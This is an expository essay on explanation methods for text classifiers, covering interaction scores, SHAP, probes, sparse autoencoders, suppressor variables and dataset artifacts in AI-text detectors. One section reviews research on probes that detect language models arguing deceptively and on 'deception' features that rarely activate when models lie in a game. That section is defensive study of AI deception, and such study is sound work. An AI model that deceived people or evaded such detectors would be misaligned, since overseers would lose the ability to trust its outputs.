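An interaction score belongs to a group of words instead of a single word. One version, the Harsanyi dividend from game theory, measures what the group adds beyond the contributions of all the smaller groups inside it. For two words it is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is the model's output. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) illustrates the idea with "take it easy", where the three words together push the output towards the meaning "calm down" and masking any one of them removes that effect.

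| Rule | Dividend of "husband" | Dividend of "anniversary" | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both" | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| "Either" | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The pair's dividend differs under each of the three rules, but the Shapley values are the same. According to *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), a word's Shapley value is its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every group it belongs to. Each word's value is therefore 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 under the "both" rule and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 under the "either" rule.

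The Shapley value of 1/2 is a correct average, and it misleads only people who mistake it for the effect of deleting the word. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that the Shapley value is "by definition unfaithful" for a non-linear model.

Some measures called "interaction scores" would not distinguish the three rules. Group ablation, for example, is the fall in the output when both words are removed together, and it equals 1 under all three.

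The dividends may not describe what the model computes. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) cites a proof that a sum of AND terms and OR terms can always reproduce a model's outputs on every masked version of a text. But more than one such sum may exist. The "either" rule can be written as one OR term of 1 or as the three AND terms in the table, 1 + 1 − 1. Both versions reproduce all four outputs exactly, so an exact match is no evidence that the network contains either set of terms.

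In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested whether interaction scores find structure that a model must be using. They trained small networks to recognize correctly nested round and square brackets without error. Such a network has to relate each opening bracket to its partner, so that pair should get the highest interaction score. They then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically. In the results below, 1 means that the expected pair always ranked highest, and random scores would give about 0.5.

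| Method | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, baseline of the other bracket type | Sentences, zero baseline | Sentences, padding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.746 | 0.668 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.577 | 0.516 |

The Shapley interaction index averages the two-word interaction over different sets of other words, and integrated Hessians apply integrated gradients twice. Two of the methods found the right bracket every time with a well-chosen baseline that swaps round brackets for square ones, but English words have no obvious counterpart to swap in. The zero baseline did poorly on brackets but gave some of the best results on sentences, so success on the artificial task was a poor predictor of success on the real one. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the "Attribution Generalisation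 problem". The sentence results are also harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much RoBERTa uses grammatical dependencies.

The amount of computation required also limits these scores. Jumelet and Zuidema scored only pairs, in sentences of at most 14 words, so that they could compute the Shapley versions exactly. A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million triples. Even with scores for all of them, a researcher could not tell the counting detector from the veto detector, because interaction scores are calculated from a model's outputs and the two detectors give the same outputs.

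### Features inside the model

To study a model's internal computation, a researcher has to look at its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Two tools make them readable. A linear probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict a property of the text from one layer's activations. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Researchers or another language model then name each feature based on the texts in which it is active.

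A probe can succeed without showing what the model computes. In the veto detector, the number of words present equals 2 − h − a, so a linear probe would recover the count perfectly even though the detector does not count words.

The main experiment in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared SHAP scores for autoencoder features with the effect of changing those features. It used GPT-2 Small, sentences from film reviews, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features on the activations of layer 7. A linear probe on these features classified sentences as positive or negative with 76 per cent accuracy. SHAP scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

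The researchers then steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time at the last token. They measured how far each increase shifted the model's next-word prediction from "awful" towards "wonderful". The test covered 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the probe and were active in at least 5 per cent of sentences. The table gives rank correlations over those features.

| Score of the feature | Correlation of its size with the size of the effect | Correlation of its signed value with the signed effect |
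|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP score | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered and none of which way they pushed. The probe weights did the reverse.

SHAP failed to identify the direction of features' effects almost entirely because its signed scores were averaged. In a linear model, these scores average to zero over the texts that supply the baseline. Here the scored sentences and the background sentences were different samples from the same collection of reviews, so the averages mostly reflected chance differences between the samples. For example, if a feature has a weight of +0.8 and averages 1.00 in the background and 0.97 in the scored sentences, its average SHAP score is 0.8 × (0.97 − 1.00) = −0.024. The score is negative even though increasing the feature always raises the probe's output.

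SHAP scores for single sentences reflected the direction of the features' effects better than averaged scores did, but the correlation was still weak. When the researchers removed features that were active in a given sentence, the signed correlation was 0.144 for that sentence's scores and −0.311 for the averaged scores.

Even the positive results need caution. SHAP explained the probe, while the steering acted on GPT-2, whose later layers may not use the same information as the probe. The experiment also steered features more strongly if they were typically more active, which may account for part of the 0.256 result. When the researchers repeated the linear-probe tests on ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 80 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

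Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a reason to distrust probe weights too. If two internal numbers are always equal and the model uses only the second, a probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first does not affect the output. They prove more generally that records of activations and outputs do not determine the effect of moving the activations in a direction the records don't cover.

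They also removed single features from four language models on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. When the output changed, gradients correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and probes did so in 17 to 35 per cent. The probes scored low partly because they read only the last token, while many features were active only at earlier tokens, and because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In the GPT-2 experiment, the probe and the steering both used the last token, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they show that a probe's usefulness depends heavily on where the intervention takes place.

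In a third comparison, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the direction that best detects a concept with the direction that best changes the model's behaviour, in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. On truthfulness, the best detection direction had 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations of the two classes. On sentiment, it steered about as well as that simpler direction, so the gap isn't always large.

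### Many directions for deception

Some researchers train probes to detect when a language model is deceiving, a different task from classifying people's reviews. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained probes on the activations at the last token. The probes' accuracy was near chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70 to 80 per cent for ordinary models with 7 billion or more. It passed 90 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for reasoning.

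They then counted how many directions carried the information:

1. Train a probe to separate the two kinds of argument.
2. Remove the probe's direction from the recorded activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until accuracy falls to chance.

The count was about 20 in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two of the larger ones, and Boxo and colleagues describe the larger models as having tens to hundreds of such directions. Finding one of them doesn't identify a single deception mechanism, since the probe could have used dozens of others as well. A count of 100 also doesn't mean the model has 100 mechanisms. One internal quantity might leave traces in many directions, or the two sets of arguments might differ in many ways at once, such as accuracy, tone and confidence. The procedure can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it edits a record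 of the activations and never changes what the model does.

It is also unclear whether the probes detect deception. The models argued for wrong answers because the researchers told them to, and Boxo and colleagues accept that this may not capture true deception. A probe could do well by recognizing a false claim or a trace of the instruction instead. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that earlier probes for strategic deception worked well in several settings but are not yet robust. Feature labels are no more reliable, since *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that autoencoder features automatically labeled "deception" rarely became active when models lied in a game.

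### Interventions that support a mechanistic claim

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to identifying a text classifier's mechanism. They took autoencoder features from a language model, had another model describe each one, and kept the features whose descriptions accurately predicted where the feature was active. They then used a logistic regression on these features to classify texts as human- or machine-written. One feature responds to "I" at the start of a sentence and pushes the output towards "human".

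The researchers tested the descriptions by having a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. If the description and the importance score are both right, the detector's output should change by about as much as the score implies. The rank correlation between the implied and actual changes was 0.69 to 0.81 for academic peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for a mixed collection of texts. The rewriting also shifted other features, by 11 to 88 per cent as much as the target feature, so the test did not fully isolate the effect of each feature.

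The last step of this detector is a weighted sum by design, so it is known how the detector combines its features. It is still unknown how the language model computes each feature from the words. The logistic regression is also a new classifier, and similar accuracy would not show that an existing neural detector combines its features in the same way.

For an existing detector, suppose a researcher believes that "husband" and "anniversary" act through an internal quantity that stands for a family trip. Several experiments bear on that claim:

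- Run the detector with neither word, each word alone and both. The results show which rule the mechanism has to produce.
- Hold the internal quantity at its value for a review without the words, then add the words. If they act only through this quantity, the output should stay the same.
- Copy the quantity's value from a review with both words into a run on a review with neither. The output should rise by as much as it does when the words themselves are added.
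- Make a change of the same size in a random direction. If the output moves just as much, the first result was probably a general disturbance.

Copying internal values from one review to another can distinguish mechanisms that no change to the text can. On a review with only "anniversary", the veto detector outputs 0 because h, the number that marks "husband" as missing, is 1. Replacing h with its value from a review with only "husband", which is 0, changes the output to 1. In the counting detector, c is 1 for both reviews, so copying it leaves the output at 0.

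A null result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. If either of two internal quantities is enough to produce the label "fake", removing only one doesn't change the label, just as deleting "husband" doesn't under the "either" rule. The researcher has to remove both at once to see that they matter.

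Even positive results may not identify the mechanism a network uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks trained on simple logical rules and small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. More than one circuit, meaning a set of connected internal parts, could reproduce a network's behaviour, and several algorithms passed the causal tests for matching the same network. A researcher who proposes a family-trip quantity should therefore say which rival mechanisms the experiments rule out, and look for an intervention that would have different effects under the remaining ones.

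## Words the model uses but that say nothing about the label

A fake-review detector can rely on a feature that is equally common in fake and genuine reviews. A high score for that feature is faithful to the model, because changing the feature changes the output, but it is not evidence that fake and genuine reviews differ in that feature. Statisticians have studied such features since the 1940s and call them suppressor variables. A suppressor is unrelated to the label but improves prediction by removing noise from another feature.

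*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a marker for it differs by sex. A model that includes the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees sex listed as an important feature may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

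### Topic and pronouns

Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to two features and one equation, X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of the label Y. Their example isn't about text, but here is an imaginary version that is. Y is +1 for a deceptive review and −1 for an honest one. X₂ is the topic, +1 for a business trip and −1 for a family holiday, and half of the reviews on each topic are deceptive. X₁ is the rate of first-person pronouns, measured from the average. Family holidays raise it, and so does deception. This gives four equally common kinds of review:

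| Review | Topic X₂ | Pronouns X₁ | X₁ + X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, business | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Deceptive, family | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Honest, business | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Honest, family | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Topic alone gives 50 per cent accuracy, which is no better than chance. Pronouns alone give 75 per cent, because half of the reviews have a pronoun value of 0, and those reviews are equally likely to be honest or deceptive. The sum of the pronoun and topic values, X₁ + X₂, always equals the label, so a model that computes it is always right.

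Now apply SHAP to the deceptive business review, treating the features as independent. Both features average 0 over all reviews.

1. With neither feature known, the expected output is 0 + 0 = 0.
2. With only the pronoun value known, it is 0 + 0 = 0.
3. With only the topic known, it is 0 + 1 = 1.
4. With both known, the output is 0 + 1 = 1.

Adding the pronoun value doesn't change the output, whether it comes first or second, so its score is 0. Adding the topic raises the output by 1 in either order, so the topic's score is +1, even though it is unrelated to deception.

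A global plot would mislead in the same way. Every business review has a topic score of +1 and every family review has −1, so business trips would look like a sign of lying. Both features also have a mean absolute score of 1, so they would tie in a ranking.

Whether the model relies on the topic depends on what else may change with it. Changing this review's topic value from +1 to −1 while leaving the pronouns at 0 flips the output to "honest". But if the same liar had written about a family holiday, the pronoun value would have risen to +2 and the output would have stayed at +1. Haufe and colleagues point out that the output is statistically independent of X₂, and they question what it means for such a model to "use" the feature.

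### Methods that credit suppressors

An attribution method has the statistical association property if every feature that gets a significantly non-zero score is associated with the label. A method can have this property and still miss some associated features.

Most popular explanation methods assign importance to suppressors, which are features the model uses but that carry no information about the label on their own. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a two-feature problem in which the features share random noise. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. So did permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much performance drops, and counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the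 input that would alter the decision.

Looking only at the largest weights doesn't solve the problem. In that two-feature model, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight has magnitude |c| × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large. Part of this difference comes from the features' units. SHAP also takes each feature's spread into account, so the suppressor's typical SHAP score would be about three quarters the size of the informative feature's, which is still enough to put it near the top of most charts.

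Faithfulness tests don't expose suppressors either. Removing the topic from the imaginary detector cuts its accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, so an explanation that highlights the topic passes, as an accurate description of the model should.

A confounder can get the same score as a suppressor, but it is associated with the label because it influences both the label and another feature. According to *Feature salience* (2026), unstable confounding can make a model fail on new data, while suppression often helps it. A developer who deleted the topic measure because topic is unrelated to lying would make the detector worse.

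#### Why simple models have the same problem

Training a linear model and reading its weights directly is no safer here. Any linear model that classifies all four kinds of review correctly must give the topic a positive weight, because nothing else separates the deceptive business review from the honest family one.

A weight describes what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The topic separates the classes perfectly among reviews with a pronoun value of 0, but doesn't separate them at all across the full set of reviews. Its weight reflects the comparison with pronouns held fixed, but people often read it as describing all reviews.

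If topic and pronouns were independent, the same weights of 1 and 1 would mean that each feature contributed its own evidence about deception. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model without knowing how its features are related in the training data. Training the model to use few features makes it easier to inspect, but a suppressor can remain because the model is less accurate without it.

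### Describing the model or the data

One could reply that attribution methods are meant to describe the model, and this model does use the topic. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that some applications call for scores that reflect the model and others for scores that reflect correlations in the data. They connect this choice to two versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in missing features.

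- Marginal SHAP takes the missing values from other texts, whatever the known features are.
- Conditional SHAP takes them only from texts that match the known features.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but used marginal ones as an approximation, because conditional values are much harder to compute. The two agree only when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note. In the example they are not:

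| Review | Marginal: pronouns | Marginal: topic | Conditional: pronouns | Conditional: topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, business | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Deceptive, family | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Honest, business | −2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Honest, family | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean absolute score | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

For the deceptive business review, knowing only the pronoun value of 0 or only the topic leaves both labels equally likely. Each feature therefore contributes 0 when added first and 1 when added second, for an average of 0.5. Conditional SHAP gives the topic much less credit overall, but still not zero, so it also lacks the statistical association property.

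#### What each version gives up

Marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. When it fills in pronoun values for a business review, it sometimes uses +2, which only deceptive family reviews have. The model then outputs 3, although every review in the data gets +1 or −1. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional SHAP, argues that a model's output on such combinations has little practical meaning. Unlike a linear model, a neural network may also behave unpredictably on them.

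Conditional SHAP can credit features that the model ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with two features that are always equal and a model that uses only one of them. Suppose half of all reviews contain both "my" and "husband", the other half contain neither, and a detector outputs 1 if it finds "husband" and 0 otherwise. For a review with both words, marginal SHAP gives "husband" 0.5 and "my" 0. Conditional SHAP gives each word 0.25, because every review with "my" also contains "husband". Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version because they think an explanation should show how the output changes when someone sets an input to a given value.

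Chen and colleagues found a use for each version:

- **Loans.** They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values, up to ten features in turn. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal scores, because conditional SHAP gave credit to features that the model barely used.
- **Genes.** They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and made up a drug response that depended on 40 of them. For a model trained to use few genes, conditional SHAP ranked more of the 40 near the top.
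- **Mortality.** They predicted five-year mortality from data on 25,535 people without using body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index a score, because it is correlated with features that the model did use. They suggest that this could help reveal a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers had left out.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls conditional SHAP "fundamentally unsound" from a causal perspective, while *shapr* warns that marginal values mislead when features are strongly dependent. Marginal SHAP is better for finding out what a detector relies on, provided that the unrealistic inputs don't distort the output. Neither version shows that a feature differs between deceptive and honest texts.

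The reply by Chen and colleagues therefore defends SHAP well as a description of a model, but it doesn't justify inferring from a feature's score that the feature is associated with the label. Haufe and colleagues answer that many common uses of attribution need that association. A scientist looking for signs of a disease needs it, and so does an expert who rejects a model because it highlights something irrelevant.

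#### Adding causal knowledge

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) try to remove the credit that suppressors get. Their invented example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Diabetes raises glucose by 40 units and each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4, so 100 grams have the same effect as the disease. If glucose is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because the breakfast already explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes.

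The error can also affect a feature that is associated with the label. In another of their synthetic examples, a high body mass index is associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values indicate a lower risk once two measures of blood sugar are included. Similarly, a word that is more common in fake reviews could get a score towards "genuine".

Martin and Haufe's method calculates each feature's score as if someone had set the other features by hand. Setting the pronoun value by hand gives no information about the label, so the topic's score in the review example is 0. The pronoun score for the deceptive business review is 0.5, so the scores no longer add up to the output of 1. The method also requires a map of which features influence which. Martin and Haufe used a known map for a protein dataset, but drawing one for thousands of words would be much harder.

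### Correlated features that share or swap credit

If two words usually appear together and both indicate the same class, a detector can use either one or both. Suppose "husband" and "anniversary" always occur together. A detector with a weight of 1 on "husband" and 0 on "anniversary" gives the same outputs as one with the weights reversed, or with 0.5 on each. Marginal SHAP ranks the words differently for each detector, and each ranking is faithful to its detector.

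A low score is therefore weak evidence that a word is unrelated to the label, since a correlated word may have received the score instead. Some training methods make this more likely. Chen and colleagues compared the lasso, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group, with the elastic net, which spreads weight across the group. Marginal SHAP identified more of the 40 relevant genes with the elastic net than with the lasso. The elastic net took seconds to train, while calculating conditional SHAP values took six hours.

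The random seed used in training can determine which feature an explanation ranks higher. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They also proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every pair of features) at once. If two features are interchangeable, either is equally likely to rank above the other.

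The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the absolute SHAP scores, and report a tie when two features can't be separated. This would keep a researcher from basing a theory of deception on "husband" when "anniversary" would have ranked higher with another seed. But averaging doesn't remove suppressors. Every accurate linear model of the four kinds of review needs the topic, so the topic would get a high score in every model.

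### Sentences with known associations

Tests on real sentences also find scores on words unrelated to the label. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote each in female, male and non-binary versions. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The classifier has to identify the version. Every unaltered word appears equally often in all three classes, so only the altered words are associated with the label.

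One dataset changes all the gendered words, while a harder one changes only those that refer to the subject of the sentence, so "Aunt" stays the same in every version. Each dataset has 4,830 sentences, 966 of them for testing. The four methods used to train BERT ranged from adjusting only the final classifier to fine-tuning the whole model. Accuracy was 98.7 to 99.8 per cent on the first dataset and 90.2 to 98.8 per cent on the harder one.

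They then measured what share of the total score fell on the altered words. If two words in a sentence of 20 are altered, random scores would give a share of about 0.10, and perfect ones would give 1. Most methods stayed below 0.25 on the harder dataset but often exceeded it on the easier one. Integrated gradients did best on BERT, and LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP also did comparatively well. None of them matched a baseline that computed each word's covariance with the label without using the model.

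Part of the gap may come from BERT rather than the explanation methods. Pretraining could have taught BERT to associate "kitchen" with women, in which case a high score for "kitchen" would be faithful to the model. There is some support for this in the results, since retraining or fine-tuning BERT's embeddings moved more of the score onto the altered words, although accuracy hardly changed on the easier dataset. Explanations also scored better for a small model with no pretraining. Wilming and colleagues mention suppressors as another possible cause, but the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

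The real evidence for a label can also be a word's absence, and no method can highlight a missing word. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) tests this with texts whose label depends only on whether they contain the name "John" or a random word in its place. For texts without the name, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network, spread relevance more evenly over the words. The highest averages seemed to fall at the beginning and end of the text and around the replaced word, none of which carries information about the class. Similarly, if a detector labels reviews "genuine" because they lack "luxury", the highlighted words may be ones that happen to be there.

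### Comparing the classes directly

A researcher can test whether a word is associated with the label by counting the reviews in each class that contain it. Suppose "my" appears in 220 of 400 fake reviews (55 per cent) and 160 of 400 genuine ones (40 per cent). The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Counting reviews instead of occurrences keeps one long review that repeats "my" from dominating the result. For a measured feature such as pronoun rate, the researcher can compare the averages of the two classes.

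In the imaginary detector, this check shows that half of the reviews in each class are about business trips, while the average pronoun value is +1 in deceptive reviews and −1 in honest ones. With a large vocabulary, some words will seem to differ by chance. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 250 of 5,000 unrelated words would do so. Researchers should therefore correct for the number of words tested, or choose the words on one part of the data and count them on another. Even a difference that holds up may disappear in reviews collected in another way.

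A version of the check called Pattern still takes the model into account by computing the covariance between each feature and the model's output. It gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero in the two-feature problem that Wilming and colleagues analysed. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions extend the method to non-linear models.

Checking one feature at a time can miss words that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe make this point with a label that is the product of two independent features. A word might indicate a fake in long reviews and a genuine review in short ones. It could then be equally common in both classes overall, and a researcher would see the difference only by counting long and short reviews separately. But counting within groups can make a suppressor look informative. Among reviews with a pronoun value of 0, every business review is deceptive and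 every family review is honest. A researcher can't tell from the counts alone whether such a pattern reflects how liars choose their topics or how topics affect pronouns, and so also needs to know how the features came about.

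## Real traits of AI-written text or accidents of the dataset

Counting can show that a word or writing habit is more common in one class of a dataset, but not whether the same holds for texts outside that dataset. Detectors of AI-written text are a good case for studying this because researchers have built several large collections of human and machine text in different ways, so they can train a detector on one and test it on another.

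Suppose a team copies student essays from a website and has a language model write essays on the same topics. The student essays keep their line breaks between paragraphs, but the team's script strips them from the model's essays. The number of paragraphs is now a cue, a feature that carries information about the class. It is also a dataset artifact, because the association comes from how the team built the dataset rather than from who wrote the essays. The artifact is in the data whether or not a detector uses it. A detector that learns "one paragraph means AI" has learned a shortcut, which fails when AI texts keep their line breaks.

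A well-known artifact appears in datasets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words are correlated with contradictions in training data written by crowdworkers, but not in text people produce under more natural conditions.

A cue can also fail on new data without being an artifact. If one version of a language model overuses "delve", that is a real trait of its writing, but the next version may not share it. A detector that relied on the word would then need retraining, while one that relied on an artifact such as stripped line breaks would need a better dataset.

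### Can a single word be a fair clue?

Researchers disagree about which associations count as spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the broadest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that all associations between single words and labels are spurious in tasks that require understanding language. "Amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so they argue that the word alone should leave positive and negative labels equally likely. They accept that "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, and that a developer who only wants accurate labels should use this association. But they object that a model can use it without understanding how people express opinions.

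They also model how such associations get into a dataset. Imagine that a word is equally common with both labels, but the person collecting examples finds it odd with one of them and rejects a share r of those cases. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share with the other label is

1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2, the share is 0.556 instead of 0.5. The test statistic for a share p among n examples is z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n). With 100 examples, z is about 1.1, which could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it is about 11. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the artifact more statistically significant but doesn't reduce it.

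Gardner and colleagues applied the test to a large set of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, correcting for the number of different words tested, about 28,000. Even "for", "to" and "there" were associated with particular labels. When the researchers gave a trained classifier single words as input, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for strongly associated words than for weakly associated ones.

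Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition treats two different cases alike. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". But replacing "pizza" with "movie" would leave the opinion positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" would not. Both words are informative because they help predict the label, but the label is invariant only to changes in "pizza".

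Suppose 40 per cent of a town's reviews praise pizza, 40 per cent criticize sushi, 10 per cent criticize pizza and 10 per cent praise sushi. Then 80 per cent of pizza reviews are positive. In a town with the opposite tastes, only 20 per cent would be, and a classifier that had learned to treat "pizza" as a sign of a positive review would usually be wrong about them. The word "amazing" would mislead the classifier this badly only if its meaning changed.

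A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. If "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common, none of the four words alone predicts whether the opinion is positive, yet changing either word in a phrase reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that no statistical test can identify spurious associations without knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) supports this view, arguing that in most language tasks the label depends on many of the features that Gardner's definition would rule out.

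Eisenstein's position is the more convincing one for AI-text detection. Who wrote a text is not part of its meaning, so there is no reason to expect a single feature to be uninformative. Cause and effect also run in a different direction than in his example, because the author produces the text. He notes that the question for such tasks is whether a feature would change if the label changed. For the essays, the question is whether the number of paragraphs would differ if a machine had written on the same topic and the same script had processed both texts. Few datasets are built carefully enough to answer this directly. Testing on a dataset from another source is a substitute, since an accident of one collection is unlikely to recur in the other.

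### Moving a detector between two benchmarks

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*. They measured 38 properties of each text, including its number of paragraphs, its share of pronouns and how far the program gzip could compress it. For each dataset they kept the 30 most useful properties and trained four standard classifiers on them.

Both datasets come from detection competitions held in 2025. PAN CLEF has about 24,000 training texts, covering essays, news and fiction. Its human-written texts come largely from the free library Project Gutenberg and from writers told to disguise their style. COLING has about 611,000 English training texts, and its human-written texts come from sites such as Wikipedia, Reddit and the advice site WikiHow.

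The F1 scores below combine the share of AI texts that the detector catches with the share of its "AI" labels that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100. The last row, calculated from the class sizes, is for a detector that labels every text "AI".

| Classifier | Tested on COLING, trained on PAN CLEF | Tested on COLING, trained on COLING | Tested on PAN CLEF, trained on COLING | Tested on PAN CLEF, trained on PAN CLEF |
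|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 | 97.34 |
| XGBoost | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 | 96.94 |
| Random forest | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 | 95.82 |
| Logistic regression | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 | 95.48 |
| Always "AI" | 77 | 77 | 78 | 78 |

An XGBoost model, which adds up many small decision trees, scored 96.94 on PAN CLEF, the dataset it was trained on, but 67.23 on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues take such drops as evidence that the detectors had learned the peculiarities of one dataset. They also suggest that COLING is simply harder, and their results give this considerable support. An XGBoost model trained on COLING scored only 78.53 there, so training on a different dataset accounts for about 11 of the 30 points lost. For the support vector machine and logistic regression, training on PAN CLEF instead of COLING made almost no difference to the COLING score.

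Detectors trained on COLING scored 78 to 83 on PAN CLEF, about as well as on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may have made these detectors more robust. But they scored 13 to 19 points below detectors trained on PAN CLEF, and most did barely better than labelling every text "AI". Something in PAN CLEF makes its human and AI texts easy to separate, and the COLING detectors did not learn it. It could be in the human texts, since old novels and deliberately disguised prose are unusual samples of human writing.

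The F1 score also doesn't show how poor the COLING detectors are. Pudasaini and colleagues report that their best one, tested on 10,000 texts, labelled 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74 per cent) as AI. The SHAP scores for this model therefore explain the decisions of a detector that mislabels most human texts.

#### Newer generators

They also tested two of the detectors on texts from three language models released after both datasets were complete. The table gives the share of AI texts that each detector labelled human.

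| Generator | Number of texts | Support vector machine trained on PAN CLEF | Random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% | 3.51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% | 18.40% |

This test had no human texts, so a detector that labelled everything "AI" would have scored perfectly. The forest's low miss rates for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek therefore mean little. The support vector machine's results are more informative, because it mislabelled only 6 per cent of human texts on PAN CLEF. It missed 2 per cent of the AI texts there but 23 per cent of those from GPT-5.2, so at least some of what it had learned did not apply to that model. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and these figures don't measure how often the detectors would miss their texts.

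One result, however, suggests that the classifiers learned more than accidents of the PAN CLEF dataset. Pudasaini and colleagues combined the four PAN CLEF classifiers and tested them on Ghostbuster, a third dataset, which contains writing by people, ChatGPT and Claude. The combination averaged 94.6, while the best of the four had averaged only 64.0 by itself.

### Does a new ranking mean a new association?

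Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP to find out why the detectors failed to transfer. On PAN CLEF the top feature was part-of-speech diversity, a measure of how evenly a text uses nouns, verbs and so on. On COLING the top two were the number of paragraphs and the compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size). They argue that the important features would have stayed the same if the detectors had learned inherent properties of machine writing.

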